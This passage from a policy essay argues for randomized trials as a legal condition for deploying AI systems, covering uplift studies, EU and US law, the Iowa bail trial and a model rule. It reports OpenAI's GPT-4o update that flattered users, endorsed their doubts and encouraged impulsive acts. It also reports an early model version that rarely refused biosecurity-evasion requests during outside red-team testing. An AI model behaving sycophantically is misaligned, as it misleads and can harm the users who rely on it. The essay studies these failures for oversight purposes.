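A later analysis supports that warning. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If better advice had given all 77 a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 32 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That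 estimate is probably too high, since the 29 may have been more able than the rest, but it shows how much the result could depend on the model.

A developer could reasonably cite the trial for a new model that is no better at the relevant tasks than the models of mid-2025, but not for today's leading models, which are much more capable. The control group's result still applies. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often novices would succeed with only the internet, and the trial provided an estimate to compare later groups with.

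Repeating the trial for every release would be impractical. One of its leaders wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. He proposes a trial about every six months, with several models in each, and cheaper tests for releases in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is fairly easy. But the proposal works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, and a company can't take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

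### When people refuse to work without AI

A trial needs people willing to be in the control group, and METR's studies of software developers show how quickly that willingness can shrink. The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), had 16 developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

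METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which was another reason developers declined.

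A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has three such tasks and seven that take two hours either way. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 74 without it. If the developer submits only the seven, the study finds no difference.

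The measured effects are therefore probably too small. In the second study, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then but can't tell by how much.

METR is considering shorter studies with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, but then people who refuse to give up AI for the whole study would not enroll. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring a trial before a tool spreads. General-purpose chatbots have already spread, so most future trials of them will have to compare one AI system with another.

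### OpenAI's test of a flattering update

AI companies can run huge trials of that kind at little cost, because they can give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. Software companies call this an A/B test. OpenAI ran one before it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the test compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how they used the product. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27 it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began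 withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished about a day later.

The test assigned users at random, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in training the update, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned what the company had trained it to do. The test did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A rule that required only a randomized trial would have allowed this update.

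In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Harm from flattery could take months to appear, for example if someone gradually loses touch with friends who disagree with them. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. A company that updates this often could keep a small random group of consenting users on the old version for six months and ask both groups about their sleep, their relationships and any decisions they regret.

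Even with the right questions, a trial could still miss rare harms. Suppose the update led one user in 100,000 to do something seriously dangerous. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so about 5,000 people would be affected. A test with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of them. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophantic behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good. That is the right policy, because experts who talk to a model for an hour can notice flattery that thousands of satisfied users don't report.

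### Why a trial can't rule out a catastrophe

Suppose each use of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A trial with 10,000 uses would have a 99% chance of producing no catastrophes. By the rule of three, researchers would need 3 million uses without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than one in a million.

Even a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per use would not be reassuring. If people use the model a billion times a year, that risk means 1,000 catastrophes a year. To keep the expected number to one per century, the risk would have to be below one in 100 billion. To show this, researchers would need to observe 300 billion uses without a catastrophe, which would take 300 years at that rate.

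These figures also depend on every use being equally risky, but deliberate misuse comes from very few people. If one user in ten million would attempt a mass attack, a trial with 100,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. An attacker would also be unlikely to volunteer for a study that records every conversation. The researchers would have helped cause any catastrophe that happened during the trial.

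Researchers therefore have to break the risk into parts:

Expected catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose there are two serious attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one every 500 years. If a model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the rate rises to one every 100 years. If it also doubles the number of attempts, the rate rises to one every 50 years. An uplift trial, in which volunteers stand in for attackers and perform harmless tasks, can help estimate the fivefold increase in the chance of success, but it provides no evidence about the number of attempts.

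A survey of 77 forecasters and experts suggests that trial results and the risk of catastrophe are only loosely connected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked them to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, about five times the actual share. Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, the 65 who answered again lowered their median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they would put the chance at 0.7%. These risk estimates are judgments that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes.

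### Harm that reaches both groups

Comparing people who have a model with a control group can reveal a harm only if the harm doesn't affect both groups equally. Suppose researchers give a model to a randomly chosen half of one million people, and someone in that half uses it to shut down the power grid. Everyone loses electricity, so the trial shows no difference between the groups. The same would happen if the model helped someone start an epidemic or made voters stop trusting the news.

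Randomizing larger units solves part of the problem. The French study of jobseekers measured harm to people outside the program by comparing whole local labor markets, and a similar design could test how an AI system affects jobs in a town. But people can use a chatbot from anywhere, and epidemics and computer worms cross borders, so no region can serve as a control group unaffected by the model.

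### Evidence that can take a trial's place

For catastrophic risks, a regulator has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Tests of what a model can do are the cheapest. If experts can't get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards removed, the risk from amateurs is probably low. But models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can seldom settle whether the risk is low. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

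If capability tests can't rule out dangerous help, the regulator should assume that the model can give it and require evidence that safeguards work. Outside testers can provide some of that evidence quickly. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the research group received access to an OpenAI model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. With a separate layer of filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout. No laboratory trial could have found this weakness in 18 days. But the test covered only certain requests, and a patient attacker may find others that work.

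Companies can also monitor real use to see what people with bad intentions try. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company described five cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Nobody knows how many others it missed, and a company can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Releasing a model for download therefore requires stronger evidence beforehand than offering it through a service that the company can restrict.

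Uplift trials are still worth running alongside these measures because they can reveal a danger, even though they can't rule one out. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. A regulator should act if a trial of 150 people finds a large effect, but the safeguards are still necessary if it finds none.

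### Trials of narrower uses

A trial can still work well when a general-purpose model does one job for a known group of people, the outcome is common, and any harm falls mainly on the people in the trial. Penda's clinics tested GPT-4o in this way. Their results are useful to other clinics, but they are not evidence about whether the same model flatters lonely people.

In education, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) reports that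 a different tutor may have helped struggling middle schoolers with math. A school that wants an AI tutor therefore needs evidence about that tutor and students of a similar age. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 studies that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but cautions against generalizing broadly from them to American schools.

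Developers can also run trials of safeguards. A company could randomly give half of its users a stricter biology filter and count how many legitimate research questions each version blocks. Expert testers could try to get past both versions to see whether the stricter one stops more attacks.

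## Making a trial a legal condition of deployment

A company can choose to run a randomized trial of its own product, but neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires one before an AI system goes into wide use. Making a trial a condition of deployment would therefore require new law.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before sale. The developer has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as hiring, welfare, policing and justice (Annex III), and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and aircraft (Annex I).

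Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, developers assess their own systems for almost all Annex III uses, with no outside body involved. The main exception is biometric identification. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses without a new law, but the assessors would still check the same requirements. The Act requires developers to test against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand, which is good practice. But it does not require random assignment or a control group, and a test on past data can satisfy the rule.

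Article 60 comes closest to a trial. It lets developers test a high-risk system on real cases before sale, under a plan that a national authority approves. It differs from a gate in several ways:

| | Article 60 | What a gate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test compulsory? | No | Yes, for the riskiest uses |
| Control group | Optional | Required, with random assignment |
| Longest test | Six months, plus six more after notice to the authority | As long as the outcome takes to appear |
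| Authority fails to answer within 30 days | The test can go ahead, unless national law forbids approval by silence | The trial waits, and someone else decides |
| Public record of the test | Only if the developer agrees | Always |

The Penda trial, which enrolled patients for 12 weeks, would fit within the time limit. Enrollment took 16 months in the Colorado child-protection trial and about two and a half years in the Dane County bail trial, so both would exceed it. The secrecy is a bigger flaw, because although developers must tell the authority how a test ended, a hospital choosing between two products may never learn that one of them did badly in its test.

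The European Union's *Article 60a* (2026) extends such real-world tests to AI in other products, including aircraft and, since this year, machinery. Member states can permit these tests if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent and the time limit. It need not include registration in the EU database or Article 60's condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These tests are also optional, and they are meant to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, not whether people do better with it.

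The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added Article 60a in July, also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as welfare and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

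The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Developers can also keep selling a model that was on the market before the new dates without added obligations, unless they significantly change its design. Only systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old alert indefinitely.

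### What American law requires

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Medical devices come closest to facing a legal check before deployment, but most AI devices take the easiest route, called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually with technical tests and past data. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route, which may require clinical data. High-risk devices need premarket approval, but the FDA can accept a study that isn't randomized. These rules are why so few authorized AI devices have gone through a trial. Congress has also exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves.

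In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff and give people a way to appeal. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in practice, but they need not include a control group. Agencies can waive a requirement in writing, and small pilots are exempt.

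These rules apply to veterans' hospitals but not to county courts, city police forces or local child-protection offices, where most of the tools in the American trials were used. State laws on frontier AI don't fill that gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to run randomized trials. That is reasonable for the catastrophes these laws mainly address, because a trial can't rule those out, but the laws don't cover tools like bail scores and sepsis alerts.

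### Proposals for a gate, and the objections

Before Véliz, the lawyer Andrew Tutt also wanted something like the FDA for algorithms. In 2017 he proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer justified it, for example by showing that it is accurate and does not discriminate. Both proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, but only Tutt called for trials.

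Critics object first to the cost. A trial that can detect a modest effect may need tens of thousands of people, and a tool that only a few small counties want might never earn back the expense. The best reply is that many trials can use procedures and records that already exist. Dane County assigned cases by odd and even case numbers, and the Colorado researchers measured harm with hospital records. Agencies that want the same tool can also share a trial. Still, a trial requirement would probably prevent some useful tools for small markets from being built.

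Delay is a more serious problem, because people die waiting for things that work. Suppose 100,000 patients a year develop sepsis. Experts think that a new alert has a 30% chance of preventing 2,000 deaths a year, a 50% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 1,000 extra deaths. If every hospital installed it now, it would save 400 lives a year on average:

0.3 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 400

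If hospitals wait a year for a trial that gives the right answer, they install the alert only if it works, and the average number of lives saved rises to 0.3 × 2,000, or 600 a year. Over ten years, immediate use saves 4,000 lives on average, while waiting a year for the trial saves 5,400 (nine years at 600).

But if the trial and the approval together take more than three years and four months, immediate use does better over the ten years. It also does better if the trial takes one year and the alert is obsolete in less than three. The example somewhat favors the trial by assuming that nobody would otherwise discover a harmful alert, and somewhat favors immediate use by assuming that no patient benefits from the alert during the trial. Even so, it suggests that a trial requirement needs deadlines for the regulator, and that a product with a short life needs a quick trial or one whose result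 will also apply to its successors.

Requiring trials could also entrench large companies, which can afford several failed trials when a start-up can't afford one. European law tries to reduce this problem by giving small companies free access to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the development and testing of new systems. A trial requirement could go further by including loans for small developers' trials, repaid from later sales. A public field trial might even help small developers, since a court choosing a system has little other reason to trust an unknown firm over a famous one.

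The last objection comes from people who want more regulation. Officials and companies can always ask for better evidence, and by demanding randomized trials they can put off a rule for five years. Whether this happens depends on what the law allows in the meantime. When Europe's standards were late, the EU postponed the obligations, and companies could keep selling the systems. If a trial is a legal condition of deployment, the system should stay in small-scale use when the evaluator or the regulator is late.

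### How Iowa stopped its trial

Iowa shows how a demand for evidence can also stop its collection. In January 2018, Polk County, which includes Des Moines, began a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the score that Dane County was testing. Judges could see the score if a booking number was even. Linn County joined in July but used each person's identification number, so that anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. In *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018) say they planned two years of randomization and two of follow-up. They had warned at the start that credible results would take three to four years.

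After four months, the Iowa House voted 56 to 40 to end the pilot, as Sostaric (2018) reported. Gary Worthan, a Republican representative, worried that people charged with major crimes would go free. He also complained that legislators could not see the computer program, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018). Jerry Evans, who helped oversee the program in Polk County, said that more people were being released and that he had seen no spike in violent crime, an impression the trial could have tested.

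Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed a provision that would have ended the pilot immediately. Her veto message, reprinted in Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018), praised the score as objective and said the state should study ways to make the pretrial system fairer. But she told state agencies to stop taking part on December 31, 2018. If the data then showed that the program served the public, she wrote, legislators should consider a new law to authorize it.

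No useful data could exist by then. The foundation that had paid for the score asked the researchers for an early report anyway, and they delivered one in December. In the data, 4,266 of 6,690 eligible cases in Polk County and 234 of 607 in Linn County had ended. Cases that end quickly tend to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records, so they could not represent the rest. Griffin and colleagues found no credible evidence that the score had changed anything, refused to endorse their own figures, and asked officials to let the trial finish. They had worked so quickly that they had to replace the report 18 days later to correct the data.

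In 2019, Worthan added a ban on the score to a budget bill. The Iowa General Assembly's *Senate File 615* (2019) ended the pilot and barred courts from using the score in decisions about pretrial release until legislators specifically authorize it. The governor could strike out single sections of such a bill. Reynolds (2019) struck out two, both about the attorney general's powers, but left the ban in place.

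Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*, from an openly opinionated politics blog, points to the bail industry. Bail bond companies lose business when judges release more people without cash bail. A large one hired lobbyists before the 2018 session, and one of the brothers who run it gave $28,050 to Republican legislators' campaigns that year, up from $1,100 to lawmakers and candidates the year before. The donations don't show that money changed anyone's vote, and Worthan said that his colleagues were concerned about transparency. That objection is weak here because the nine factors behind the score were public, though it would be fair against a secret formula.

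Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, wanted the program to continue. Its state director told Bleeding Heartland that he had discussed with the governor's staff how to find data to justify an extension, but "Unfortunately, the Harvard study failed to provide that data." The state had set a deadline that the study could not meet, and the missed deadline then counted against the program.

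An elected legislature is entitled to ban a bail score, and no trial requirement should prevent that. But Iowa could have stopped using the score and still learned from it, because the ban covered the score's use in court but not the study of records from cases already assigned. Polk County had 6,690 such cases, more than Dane County enrolled in its whole trial. If about 28% of people had committed a new crime, as in Dane County, two years of follow-up would have measured the score's effect to within about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in Dane County. The follow-up would have cost little and put no further defendants at risk.

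### Two ways to pass

A regulator also has to decide what counts as passing. It could require proof of benefit, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the side of improvement, or only that the interval exclude any harm beyond a fixed margin. The trials in Dane County, Kenya, Colorado and Sweden show how much this choice matters. Each row below uses one outcome that matters to the people affected.

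| Trial and outcome | Best estimate | Worst case in the interval | Proved benefit? | Harm above 5% excluded? | Above 10%? | Above 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, new crime | 4% more | About 13% more | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penda, treatment failure (odds) | 23% lower | 8% higher | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado, injury visits | 21% fewer | About 2% more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
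| MASAI, interval cancers | 12% fewer | 18% more | No | No | No | Yes |

The MASAI team fixed its 20% margin in advance. The other margins are illustrative, and the Penda team set none before its trial. On the same data, Penda's assistant would pass if the margin were an odds ratio of 1.10 and fail if it were 1.05. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the result can therefore decide whether the system passes.

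No system passes the first test on these outcomes. Colorado's score would pass if the regulator chose the broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment, where the p-value was 4.6%. MASAI would pass if the regulator chose the number of cancers found at screening, but some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

The second test is no easier than the first if the margin is narrow. Judging from the width of Penda's interval, an assistant with no effect would have had only about an 8% chance of passing with a margin of 1.10. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would have needed roughly 25 times as much data, which means thousands of clinicians. A regulator that wants a narrow margin has to be willing to organize a trial of that size.

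The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of harm. A 20% margin would allow up to 54 more people committing new crimes per 1,000 arrestees in Dane County, four more treatment failures per 1,000 patients at Penda, and about one more missed cancer per 3,000 women in Sweden. The regulator should therefore set the margin as a number of people harmed.

Ruling out harm is also not enough to justify approval. A system that changes nothing would pass a large enough trial, and the public would then pay for it. MASAI's result is useful because the AI also saved radiologists a lot of work. In Dane County, the score did not significantly reduce days in jail, so even if a wide margin allowed it to pass, there would be no reason to buy it. The regulator should therefore require either a proven benefit on the main outcome, or proof that harm is ruled out together with another proven benefit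 worth having in itself, such as less jail or shorter waits.

Penda's assistant fails both versions of the requirement. Better notes are not worth much by themselves, and the trial did not prove that patients were healthier. But the best guess is still that the assistant helps. The regulator should let more clinics adopt it as part of a larger trial, rather than ban it or approve it for everyone.

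### A model rule

A legislature could write the gate as follows. The numbers are starting points for debate.

1. Outside an approved trial, nobody may use an AI system on more than 5,000 people a year to inform decisions about jail, child custody, medical treatment, police patrols or essential benefits until it has passed a randomized trial. This applies where an error could cause severe or lasting harm. The count covers everyone affected by the same system, whoever bought it.
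2. Before a trial, the regulator confirms that the use is lawful and that the system predicts what its users think it predicts. The system must also do well in a silent trial.
3. The developer pays, and the regulator chooses an independent evaluator. Small developers may pay from later sales. The regulator decides on a trial plan within 60 days, and if it misses the deadline, an independent panel decides within another 30.
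4. Before the first case, the evaluator publishes the version of the system, the sites, the main outcome, the margins, the groups to examine and the rules for stopping. It publishes the results within six months of the last follow-up, whatever they are.
5. The system passes if it proves a benefit on the main outcome, or if it excludes harm beyond the margin and proves another benefit named in advance. Either way, it must also stay within the limits set for other harms. A second team must reach the same result from the raw data.
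6. Approval lasts three years and covers only the tested use, similar sites and the changes listed in an approved plan. Where it is ethical, a small random group goes without the system during that time.
7. The regulator may exempt a system for 90 days in an emergency. It may accept other evidence where the outcome is too rare for a trial or no comparison group exists, but must then limit use more tightly. Systems already in use have two years to enter a trial.
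8. The regulator reopens an approval if a later trial disagrees, if monitoring finds serious harm, if someone finds an error in the analysis, or if the developer makes a change outside the plan. It may restrict use while it decides.
9. If officials end a trial early, the evaluator still follows the people already enrolled and publishes what it finds.

Under clause 1, a vendor can't avoid the limit by selling to a hundred small counties, each with a few hundred cases. Small users of a promising system can still start without a trial, which partly answers the objection about cost. But this exposes up to 5,000 people a year to a system that hasn't been tested in a randomized trial, so the other evidence still has to be decent.

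The third clause separates paying for a trial from controlling it. People with a stake in the product funded or helped write the Los Angeles and Swiss studies and the first Penda study. They disclosed these ties, but a rule also has to work for less scrupulous companies.

Approvals should expire because staff, populations and software change. The AI Act applies a version of this rule to certificates from outside assessors, which last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. But most Annex III developers assess themselves and need no certificate. A three-year approval would also give the regulator a regular occasion to examine the random comparison group, instead of doing so only after a scandal.

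Agencies are most likely to abuse the exemption for emergencies. Under the AI Act, a national authority can temporarily allow a system for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, before its assessment is complete. In urgent cases, police can start using a system and ask for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard the results. This rule is worth copying, though discarding the results can't undo an arrest. Limiting emergency use to 90 days would make it harder for an agency to turn an emergency into a permanent rollout.

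In Colorado, the fall in injuries lost statistical significance in the corrected analysis. If a regulator had approved the score on the first result, clause 8 would have required it to reopen its decision, and clause 5 might have exposed the problem before approval. The final clause is for cases like Iowa's. A later legislature could repeal it, but only openly, and until then the people already in the experiment would at least have helped show whether the score worked.
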